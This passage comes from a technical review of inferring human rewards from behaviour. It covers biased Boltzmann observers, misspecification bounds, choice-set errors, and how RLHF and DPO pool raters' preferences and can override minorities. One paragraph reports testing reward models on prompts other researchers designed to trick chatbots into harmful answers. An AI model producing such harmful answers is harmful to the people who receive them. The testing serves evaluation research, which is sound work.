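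In the random environments and in the driving task, an observer who always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 did far worse than one who knew the person's bias. This gap was much larger than the differences between biases when the observer had the right model. In some cases, the first observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep his initial beliefs.

Suppose a short-sighted walker reaches a fork. One path leads to a kiosk two steps away, worth 1 to her, and the other to a restaurant six steps away, worth 4. The distance doesn't reduce either value. She looks only four steps ahead, so the second path seems to be worth 0, and with β = 1 she goes to the kiosk 73% of the time. She would do the same if the restaurant were worth 100. An observer who assumes that she sees everything concludes that the restaurant is worth 1 less to her than the kiosk.

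Suppose the observer initially thinks the restaurant is equally likely to be worth 4 or 0 to her. If it were worth 4 and she could see it, she would choose the kiosk on only 5% of her walks. Each visit to the kiosk therefore multiplies the odds against the true value, 4, by about 15. After two visits, the probability he gives to 4 has fallen from 50% to 0.4%. An observer who knew that she looks four steps ahead would stay at 50%, since she would act the same way whether the restaurant was worth 4 or 0.

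In Chan and colleagues' grid example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one, a restaurant, further away. An observer infers that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one. He could discover his mistake by watching her start within four steps of both, where she would choose the restaurant 95% of the time.

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can help an observer who models it correctly. Every bias except the prospect bias had at least one setting at which the observer learned more from 30 steps of biased behaviour than from 30 steps of perfect behaviour. A perfectly rational commuter cycles every morning whether she values cycling 1 unit or 3 units more than the bus, so an observer learns only that she prefers cycling. If she is noisy with β = 1, she cycles on 73% of mornings in the first case and 95% in the second,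 so the observer can also infer how strongly she prefers it.

In the driving task, the observer had to tell four reward functions apart. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged in the same way under all four, and the observer learned almost nothing. When it planned only three steps ahead, it left the road to overtake if its reward function gave enough weight to speed. The probability that the observer gave the true reward then rose from 25% to 50%, on a logarithmic average.

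He gains from her short-sightedness only if he knows about it, but his model of it need not be exact. He did better than under the Boltzmann assumption even when he confused the two kinds of short-sightedness, for example by assuming that she gave later rewards less weight when she actually ignored everything beyond a certain point.

These experiments show what can go wrong but not how often, because the researchers chose the biases and their strength. Their Boltzmann observer also used a fixed β of 10, so it treated each choice as nearly free of error. Some of its mistakes may therefore come from overconfidence that a lower β would have reduced.

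### When a small error in the model stays small

An observer will never have a perfect model of a person, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure error in the model by the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

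Their first result, a negative one, applies to continuous actions, such as setting a slider. For any assumed model and any record of behaviour, there is a person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. Her parameter θ determines whether she likes low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). Her true θ is near 0, but she greatly overvalues numbers in a tiny interval around 1. An observer who sees her choose 1 infers a θ near 1, the opposite of the truth, even though the interval is so narrow that his model of her is almost right overall.

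Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The person's peculiarity has to affect exactly the actions in the record and vanish for every other θ. Her choice of 1 has the highest probability density, but she would very rarely choose a value in such a narrow interval, so the record does not represent her usual behaviour.

Their second result is a guarantee. Let θ* be the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones, and let π* be the person's policy and π̃ the assumed one. Then

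E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The average on the left is over possible records, and the one on the right is over the states she visits. The bound requires both policies to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of the parameters, curves downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c.

The bound is linear in the squared error, so an observer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the bound on the error. The constant c also matters. For the commuter's choice between cycling and the bus, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she cycles. It is 0.20 at 73% and 0.05 at 95%. Suppose a habit that the observer doesn't know about lowers her log-odds of cycling by 0.5. He underestimates the value of cycling by 0.5 whether it is really worth 1 or 3 more than the bus. But the divergence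 is 0.028 in the first case and 0.008 in the second, so his model fits almost four times as well in the second case with the same error in the reward.

Log-concavity rules out an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises and then more attractive again. This seems natural for simple choices, since somebody who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found a small navigation problem in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, and not in between. Even an unbiased, nearly optimal planner violates the condition there. They warn that an observer who relies on the guarantee when the condition fails could make a terrible inference without noticing.

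They also derive bounds for particular biases. If a person misjudges the dynamics, the divergence between the policies is at most

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² · (error in the dynamics)

In one of the paper's test environments, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and γ = 0.98, the bound multiplies the error by 100,000. An error of 0.01 in the dynamics would allow a divergence of 1,000, so the bound is almost useless in practice to an observer who already knows that the reward is between 1 and 4. The experiments give a better idea of the size of the errors.

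In these experiments, simulated people crossed a grid towards a goal worth 3, past lava and a nearer stopping place worth 1. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others discounted the future too steeply. The researchers also used Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward in this game was the position of the pad, and the simulated players misjudged the strength of their engines or had not finished learning the game. In every case, when the divergence was small, so was the error in the reward.

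Finally, they recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's model mixed near-optimal play with the imitation, and the observer's error about the pad's position fell as the imitation's share rose. This is encouraging but rather weak evidence, because the model improved by including more of the correct answer, the imitation of the players themselves. A psychologist trying to improve a model of human players has no correct answer to mix in, and her changes could move the inferred reward in the wrong direction.

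The results are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues. An observer who slightly misjudges a person usually infers a slightly wrong reward. A strongly short-sighted person behaves very differently from the Boltzmann model, so the error in her inferred reward is large.

### Which errors leave the best policy unchanged

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask the stricter question of which mistakes about the person do no harm at all. They assume the observer has unlimited data. The person's true reward is R, and g is the real process that turns her reward into behaviour. The observer believes the process is f, so he settles on some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). His model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if R′ is always equivalent to R.

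They use two standards of equivalence. Two rewards are equivalent under the weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and under the stricter one if they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which errors each common model is robust to.

| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Action softmax | Any error that leaves the best actions the most probable | A wrong β only |
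| Soft-optimal policy | Some errors, with no simple description | A wrong α only |
| Perfect optimality | No errors | No errors |

An observer who assumes the action softmax, which exponentiates optimal values, can be wrong about much of how a person chooses, because the softmax makes higher-valued actions more likely. In each state, he gives the highest value to the action he sees most often. If that action is the best one in every state, the reward he infers makes the right action optimal everywhere, even if he has misjudged all the differences in value. He might misjudge them because the person slips at random or chooses by some rule other than an exponential. Skalse and Abate require only that she takes every action with nonzero probability and the best actions most often.

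The soft-optimal model loses this property because it also assigns value to having options. In the two-door example, the first door leads to one action worth 1, and the second leads to ten actions worth 2 each. A person who chooses by the action softmax takes the second door 73% of the time. An observer who knows what the rooms contain, but assumes that she is soft-optimal, expects odds of 27 to 1 for the second door. He explains the lower odds by giving that door a reward of −2.3. The total value of going through it is then −0.3, so his inferred reward wrongly ranks the first door higher, even though she chose the second more often.

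Assuming perfect optimality does worst because it doesn't allow for mistakes. If the commuter takes the bus on 27% of mornings, an observer who believes she never errs has to conclude that the bus is exactly as good as cycling.

The stricter standard matters when an assistant can't offer the best option. For the commuter who is distracted on a third of mornings, the observer infers values of 0, −0.70 and −1.18 for cycling, the bus and walking, when the true values are 0, −1 and −2. The observer is right that cycling is best. But suppose the assistant has to choose between a bus pass and a bicycle scheme that has a free bicycle on 45% of mornings and leaves her to walk on the others. By the inferred values, the scheme is worth −0.65 and the bus −0.70, so the assistant picks the scheme, even though by her true values it is worth −1.10, which is worse than the bus at −1.

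The condition in the first row of the table excludes most of the simulated biases when they are strong enough to change the action a person chooses most often. The short-sighted walker, for example, usually goes to the kiosk, which is the worse choice, so an observer who uses the action softmax will not infer her true reward, however much data is available. The model allows for errors that scatter a person's choices around the best action, but when errors shift her most common choice away from it, the observer mistakes them for preferences.

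Except in special cases, none of the three models is robust to a mistake about the discount factor or the dynamics. This is because adding γf(s′) − f(s) to a reward does not change the behavior of a person who discounts by γ. An observer who assumes a different discount factor cannot rule out additions that make no difference under the assumed factor but change the best policy under the person's actual factor.

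Suppose a person has a discount factor of 0.95 and can choose between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 5 after 20 steps. The later reward is worth 1.79 to her now, so she slightly prefers the earlier one. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers that the later reward is only 2.19 instead of 5. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, since researchers often choose it rather arbitrarily.

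Their standards are pass or fail, so an inferred reward that differs slightly from the true one can fail in the same way as its exact opposite. They expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies, but left this open and proposed measuring the distance between rewards. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines how large the errors are.

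### Options the person did not have

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person is choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger packet in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If she buys the same packet every week, the robot will become more certain of this.

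They sorted such errors by whether the best option was open to the person and by whether the robot's list of options was too short, too long or partly different from hers. They then simulated 24 cases of each type on grids with lava, where the person showed the robot the best path on her own list. *Regret* is the reward the robot loses by planning with what it inferred from the wrong list instead of the right one.

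| Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly different | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Partly different | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so the wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The first two averages cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that they must cancel if the person would choose the same option from either list and the two lists are equally likely to be swapped, because a swap that makes the robot's inference worse in one case makes it better in the other.

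The last row includes one case with a regret of 24.7. In the paper's example of this type of error, the person can choose only between two long paths through lava, and she takes the slightly less bad one. The robot's list of her options also includes several shorter, safer paths. Since she seems to have picked the worst path on the list, the robot infers that she likes both lava and long walks, when she dislikes both.

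In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to assume that reaching a goal ends the task. The robot also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. It therefore inferred a badly wrong reward, which led to a loss of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards a long list, which makes the worst type of error less likely. This advice doesn't help in the peanut example, where the robot's list was already too long. Adding every packet in the shop would only give it more products that the shopper seems to have rejected.

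### Tests with real players

Laidlaw and Dragan compared their policy-level model with Boltzmann rationality on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. The game defines the reward, so it was known. Both models predicted each player's next action from the actions so far.

In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted people no better than random guessing did. The policy-level model did nearly as well as a program trained on other people's games, although the only human play it had seen was the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. It succeeded because the players returned to the same situation several times and made the same poor move each time. The Boltzmann model kept predicting a better move.

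Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners using each model and tested them with a program that imitated human players. Partners trained with the policy-level model scored consistently higher than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Giving the artificial partners a memory of the other player's earlier moves made little difference, which is odd if the policy-level model's advantage comes from learning from those moves. The researchers suspect that partners with a memory were harder to train.

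Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, it will be impossible to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. This is too strong as a general claim, because under Skalse and Abate's theorem an observer can predict the probabilities badly and still find the best policy. But the theorem applies only if people take the best action most often, and these players repeatedly preferred a worse one. Laidlaw and Dragan did not test whether their own model infers rewards more accurately.

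Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, keep the Boltzmann model and try to choose β better. A person may be clumsy when demonstrating a task with a joystick but quite reliable when comparing two recordings of it, so they estimate β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops.

To estimate β, researchers first ask a person to act as though she had a certain reward. If a commuter is told to treat cycling as worth 1 more than the bus, and she then picks it 95% of the time, her β is about 3. Choices reveal only the product of β and the reward, but the researchers can work out β here because they supplied the reward. The method assumes that people pursue an assigned goal as carefully as their own.

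Their simulations show that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person's choice falls short of the best option by d, its probability under her true reward is at most exp(−β · d). With d = 1, this limit is 37% at β = 1 and 0.005% at β = 10. A single mistake can therefore lead an observer who assumes a high β to reject her true reward. Assuming a low β makes him learn more slowly, but he can recover from her mistakes.

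They also claim to prove that a low β does no harm if the person never errs, because the true reward then fits best at any β. This isn't true in general. If the commuter cycles every morning, a gap of 3 fits the record better than the true gap of 1 at every positive β. But the observer still learns that she prefers cycling, so the practical advice holds.

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β improved the inferred reward for short-sighted people and for those who care only about the best moment, but not for optimists. For short-sighted people, the fitted β was about the same whatever their reward, so a value measured on one task could be used on another. For optimists, it varied with the reward, and when the optimism was strong, no combination of reward and β could reproduce their behaviour well.

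The Boltzmann model could closely reproduce the behaviour of people who hardly looked ahead, but it could do so equally well with many different rewards, so a good fit did not guarantee a good inference. In most cases, an observer who knew the bias inferred the reward considerably better than one who had only fitted β.

The best kind of question also depended on β. A demonstration was the most informative when the person was careful, because she chose it from a great many possibilities. A comparison was better for a careless person. The observer usually learns little about the reward from a nearly random demonstration, but can choose the two options in a comparison so that even an unreliable answer is useful.

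The researchers tested the method on seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by using slippery controls. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the program could select the type of feedback. Seven people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit elsewhere, and slippery controls cause the kind of scattered error that a lower β describes well.

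### The case for the default and the case against it

Boltzmann rationality needs little data, carries over to new tasks, and lets an observer combine demonstrations, comparisons and other feedback in one calculation. Skalse and Abate prove that the recommended policy will be correct for people who mostly do the right thing and sometimes slip. Ghosal and colleagues say that fitting β gives some protection even against biases the model does not describe, but they caution against treating all human behaviour as noisily rational, especially where safety is at stake.

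Replacing the Boltzmann assumption with a catalogue of biases has its own risk, because the observer could "correct" a person who made no mistake. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted a standard model of trial-and-error learning to the choices of a simulated agent that learned by Bayes' rule. The fitted model showed a positivity bias, in which good news about a chosen option has more effect than bad news, and a confirmation bias, in which bad news about the options not chosen also has more effect than good news. The simulated agent had neither bias, so both came from the model. Psychologists had reported the same two biases in people after fitting the same kind of model.

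The right bias is also difficult to learn from behaviour. Hong and colleagues report that researchers who had earlier tried to learn biases from demonstrations across several similar tasks concluded that this is hard without prior knowledge of the bias.

The case against the default is that its errors do not average out. More data brings the observer closer to the truth when a person's mistakes are independent, but makes him more certain of the wrong reward when they are systematic, as happened with the walker and the kiosk. He then gives that reward to an assistant as a description of what the walker wants. An assistant that could easily drive her to the restaurant would take her to the kiosk, although she missed the restaurant only because she had not looked far enough ahead.

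Two papers from 2026 try to repair the assumption without giving it up. The first, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, argues that a single fixed β treats all departures from the reward as uniform noise. It proposes adjusting β to give more weight to choices that are likely to reflect the person's reward more faithfully. This could work if the observer can tell which choices a bias has affected and still has enough unaffected ones. It would not help with the walker if every record of her started from the same fork, because giving less weight to all her choices only makes the observer less certain of the same wrong answer.

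*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who does not yet know what she likes. At each step, she follows a softmax over her current reward estimates, which approach the true values as she gains experience. The paper assumes that her total error over T choices grows no faster than T to some power below 1, so her average error per choice shrinks towards zero. If the power is one half, the upper limit on her average error after 10,000 choices is a tenth of the limit after 100. The observer's early data are misleading, but the later data outweigh them. The walker would fit this description if she eventually discovered the restaurant, but not if she turned off at the kiosk every time.

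Some disagreements about bias are about values. Chan and colleagues could call their simulated people short-sighted because they had set the correct discount factor themselves, at 0.99. No correct discount factor exists for a real person. Someone who takes a reward of 2 now over a reward of 5 in 20 steps may be failing to think ahead, or she may care less about the future. Her choice looks the same in both cases, but an observer who corrects for short-sightedness helps her in the first and overrules her in the second.

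## Human comparisons and the chatbot trained on them

Chatbot developers ask many raters which of two answers is better, fit one reward function to all the choices, and then train a language model to score well on it. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the exponential formula first to infer the reward from the raters' choices and then to derive the chatbot's behaviour from that reward.

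*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process whose reward is not given. The state is the text so far, and an action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The next state is the longer text, so the dynamics are deterministic and known, and exact inference avoids the optimism about luck that spoils it in other settings. Developers have to infer the reward because qualities such as helpfulness are hard to write as a formula.

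### From choices to a reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual sequence. Developers first train a language model on good examples. The result is the reference policy π_ref(y|x), which gives the probability of each answer y to a prompt x. They draw pairs of answers from it, show them to raters, and assume that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model:

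P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This is the softmax rule with two options and β = 1. If raters choose A with probability p, then

r(A) − r(B) = log [p / (1 − p)]

When raters prefer A 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the reward gap is log 4, or 1.39. Developers can't collect enough choices to calculate the gap for every pair this way, so they train a neural network, the reward model, to score any answer to any prompt. They adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

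As with the commuter's rewards, the raters' choices do not determine the constant added to the rewards, and each prompt has its own constant. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, point out that a chatbot's average score on a prompt could therefore be arbitrary, but in practice they could predict it from the prompt alone. For one reward model, a simple linear predictor accounted for 46% to 59% of the variation across prompts, depending on the chatbot. They suggest that reward models may end up with a common scale across prompts because developers build them from language models and train them on many prompts with few answers each. That scale would then come from the network and its training rather than from the raters' choices.

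### From a reward to a policy

In the second step, developers look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − α · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL coefficient α, which many papers write as β, sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference policy. Without this penalty, the best policy would give the highest-scoring answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and stresses that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. The paper cites translation, summarisation and dialogue systems whose output became less fluent and less varied when researchers maximised reward alone.

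To find the best policy with the penalty, define

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/α) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

E[r] − α · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = α log Z − α · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, describe π\* in terms from physics, with negative reward as energy, and note that the formula follows from the objective, regardless of the training algorithm.

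Korbak and colleagues identify the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/α) as the evidence, and π\* as the posterior. This is Levine's construction with a language model in place of the uniform prior over actions, and the "evidence" is again the designer's assumption that the behaviour is optimal. A real network can only approximate the posterior, so training it amounts to variational inference.

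They also argue that RLHF succeeds because it moves the model towards a target distribution, rather than because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without the penalty makes the model degenerate, while a method that minimises a different divergence, and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gives comparable results. They acknowledge that their account does not yet explain some regularities, such as other researchers' finding that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

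### The two steps together

Putting the inferred reward into the policy gives

**π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/α)**

The policy's odds are the reference odds times the raters' odds raised to the power 1/α. Here are the results when the reference policy is equally likely to give either answer and raters prefer A 80% of the time:

| KL coefficient α | Policy's odds for A | Probability of B |
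|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | about one in a million |

At α = 1 the two steps cancel out, and the policy chooses as the raters did. When α is below 1, the policy favors the majority's choice more strongly than the raters did. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same rule and concludes that RLHF vastly overrepresents the majority preference when people disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the limit with no penalty, where the policy ignores minority preferences.

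The raters' β and the policy's α affect the policy's choices only through their ratio. If the raters had the same opinion but were half as careful, they would choose A at odds of 2 to 1, and at α = 1 the policy would choose it at the same odds. Tired raters can therefore make a chatbot more erratic. A developer who sets α below 1 assumes that some of the raters' disagreement is error.

Equal reference odds are a simplifying assumption. If the reference policy favours B by 99 to 1, then at α = 1 the new policy gives A only 4% of the time, although 80% of raters prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse". In an experiment with the language model Llama-2-7B, the reference probabilities for pairs of answers were very often close to 0 or 1, while those implied by the reward model were much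 more even. The reference probabilities were so extreme because a long answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 100 tokens in one answer is 5% less probable than its counterpart in the other, the whole answer is about 170 times less probable.

The penalty also uses α to set both the weight of the reference policy and the sharpness of the resulting policy, as *Diverse Preference Learning* points out. A designer could set these separately by rewarding entropy with a weight a and agreement with the reference policy with a weight b. The policy would then be proportional to π_ref^(b/a) · exp(r/a). With a = 1, the reward factor would keep the raters' odds at 4 to 1 before any influence from the reference policy, however small b was.

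Sharpening can make a model less capable as well as less varied. *Diverse Preference Learning* gives the example of a model that always tries synthetic geometry, even on a problem that requires coordinate geometry. A model that tries coordinate geometry 20% of the time has an 89% chance of using it at least once in ten attempts. If it tries coordinate geometry only one time in a million, that chance falls to about one in 100,000.

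### What the 20% was

A low α can remove noise or override a minority's preference, depending on why a fifth of the choices went to B. If every rater thinks A is better but picks B by mistake in a fifth of comparisons, a chatbot trained with α = 1 copies those mistakes, and α = 0.1 removes them. If a fifth of the raters firmly prefer B, a chatbot trained with α = 0.1 almost never gives B to people who share that preference.

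The recorded choices look the same in both cases, and so does the rate at which raters agree. Two raters who each pick A with probability 80% agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons, whether they are slipping or come from a divided population. Korbak and colleagues report agreement rates among annotators of 68% in a 2020 study by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues and 72% in a 2022 study by Long Ouyang and colleagues. Such figures cannot tell a developer which α to choose. Asking each rater the same question twice would help, because raters who slip would contradict themselves 32% of the time and firm ones never would. (A systematic bias would repeat itself and look like a firm preference.)

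Even if a fifth of users really do prefer B, α = 1 serves them badly. The chatbot does not know who is asking, so it gives B to a random fifth of all users. If each user's preferred answer is worth 1 to them and the other answer 0, the average value is 0.68 at α = 1 and 0.80 if the chatbot always gives A. Asking users what they need would help the minority more than randomising.

The calculation changes if the minority has more at stake. If B is worth 5 to each person who prefers it, always giving B has an average value of 1.0, which is higher than for always giving A. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore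 trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority but may deprive poorer students of information they need to afford college.

### How one reward pools many raters

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input *hidden context*, such as the rater's identity, her mood or the instructions she received. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to such data ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. This is because each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one at the best fit, much as the taxi drivers' feature totals matched, and a higher predicted win rate requires a higher reward.

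This can reverse a majority's preference. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Raters always choose according to their rankings, and developers show all pairs equally often. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%. B's fitted reward is 0.31 higher than A's. At α = 0.1 and equal reference odds, the policy produces B about 21 times as often as A, although most raters prefer A. If the developers had left C out, A would have had the higher reward.

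B may be the better compromise, since 40% of raters put A last, but the developers did not choose it deliberately. Ranking by average also gives raters a reason to lie. If the other 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, and A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the Borda ranking with a ranking by average utility. The two agree if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer, but in general they can differ. No method that uses only single, anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited data, because each comparison records which answer a person preferred but not how strongly.

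Their remedy starts by detecting the problem with a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. In one version of the method, the text alone explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for both together. The drop revealed the hidden context, even though the training data didn't show which question each rater had answered.

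They also collected prompts that other researchers had designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. A model that judged each answer by the pessimistic end of its range did so for 13%, though its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The improvement depended on the pessimism, since the same model preferred the harmful answer for 32% of prompts when it used its average scores. These percentages describe reward models, and a chatbot trained with these models could behave differently.

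### How much value pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They assume that each user has her own utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and compares answers by a softmax with rationality parameter β. *Distortion* is the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over populations. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

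(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, a user picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. The possible average utility may then be 2.5 times what the trained policy achieves, so the policy may get only 40% of it, even with unlimited data.

The loss comes from the shape of the softmax. Suppose that 20% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other 80% value B at 0.1 and A at 0. With β = 5, the minority picks A almost every time, but the majority picks B only 62% of the time. The votes split almost evenly, so the inferred rewards are almost equal, even though A's average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. A choice probability cannot exceed 100%, so the strength of the minority's preference hardly shows in the votes. If many answers have equal win rates, a developer can only guess which is worth most.

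Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF without a KL penalty is at most the square of this bound, or 6.4 at β = 5. With a limit on the KL divergence, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. In their example, raters compare two answers, A and B, mainly with a third, C, which the reference policy hardly ever gives. The fitted reward describes these comparisons well and the rare comparison between A and B badly. Because the trained policy has to stay near the reference, it can choose only between A and B, and it chooses the wrong one.

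That example needs a large mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the reference policy gives. In the sequence Rafailov and colleagues describe, the same model produces both. Gölz and colleagues give only a lower bound on how bad RLHF can be in that case, and the bound grows in proportion to β. All of these figures are worst cases, not estimates of the loss in any existing chatbot.

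*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the win rates directly instead of fitting a reward. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable bound. In the example with three answers and no KL limit, it chooses A, because A beats both others. It cannot recover the strength of people's preferences either, so it may still pass over an answer that a minority badly needs.

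### Direct preference optimisation

Since the second step inverts the first, one can skip the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues do this in direct preference optimisation (DPO). They start from the formula for the best policy and solve it for the reward:

r(x,y) = α log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + α log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term α log Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

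P(A preferred to B) = σ( α log [π(A)/π_ref(A)] − α log [π(B)/π_ref(B)] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The likelihood of the raters' choices now depends only on the policy, and developers adjust the language model to maximise it. Each step makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so, and the adjustment is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

If the reference odds are equal, α = 0.5 and raters prefer A 80% of the time, the best fit requires 0.5 · log(odds) = log 4. The policy's odds are then 16 to 1 in favour of A, the same as after the two separate steps. DPO therefore saves work but doesn't change how the policy treats the minority, and Gölz and colleagues' results for RLHF also apply to it.

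The policy is now its own reward model, because α log(π/π_ref) gives a score to any answer. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function differs from one of this form only by a constant for each prompt, which affects neither the raters' predicted choices nor the best policy. Cao and colleagues found the same ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, and this is the special case with a single decision per prompt. The score measures how much training raised an answer's probability relative to the reference policy, so it can be high for an answer that the policy seldom gives. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* warns that the score is undefined where the reference probability is zero and unreliable where that probability is small.

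DPO matched or beat a standard form of RLHF in the original tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. But the penalty can fail when data are scarce. If five raters each choose A with probability 80%, all five will choose it about a third of the time. Raising the policy's odds for A always makes those five choices more likely, so the best-fitting policy gives A every time, whatever α is. A separate reward model has the same weakness, because the best-fitting reward gap between A and the alternative would be infinite. Fitting many prompts with shared parameters limits the effect in both cases.

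### Rewards for single tokens

A language model picks one token at a time, whereas raters judge whole answers. The soft Bellman equations connect the two. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) derives the probability of a token t after the text s under the best policy, which in the notation used here is

π(t|s) = π_ref(t|s) · exp([Q(s,t) − V(s)]/α)

Q(s,t) is the soft value of the longer text, or the reward if t ends the answer. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that one can interpret the model's outputs, before it turns them into probabilities, as these Q values. *2D-DPO* (2024) adds up the terms α log(π/π_ref) along an answer. The intermediate soft values cancel, as they did along the taxi routes, leaving the total reward minus the soft value of the prompt.

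A single token's score depends on the answers it can lead to. For example, a model can answer "No", "Yes, always" or "Yes, sometimes". The first two have a reward of 0 and the third has a reward of log 4. The reference policy gives each available word a probability of one half, and α = 1. After training, the model starts with "Yes" 71% of the time, so the word's score is log(0.71/0.5) = 0.36. "Yes" has no reward of its own, and one of the two answers that begin with it is no better than "No", but its score is positive because it can lead to "sometimes". The token scores are *advantages*, which measure how much higher an action's value is than the state's value.

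### Reward or regret

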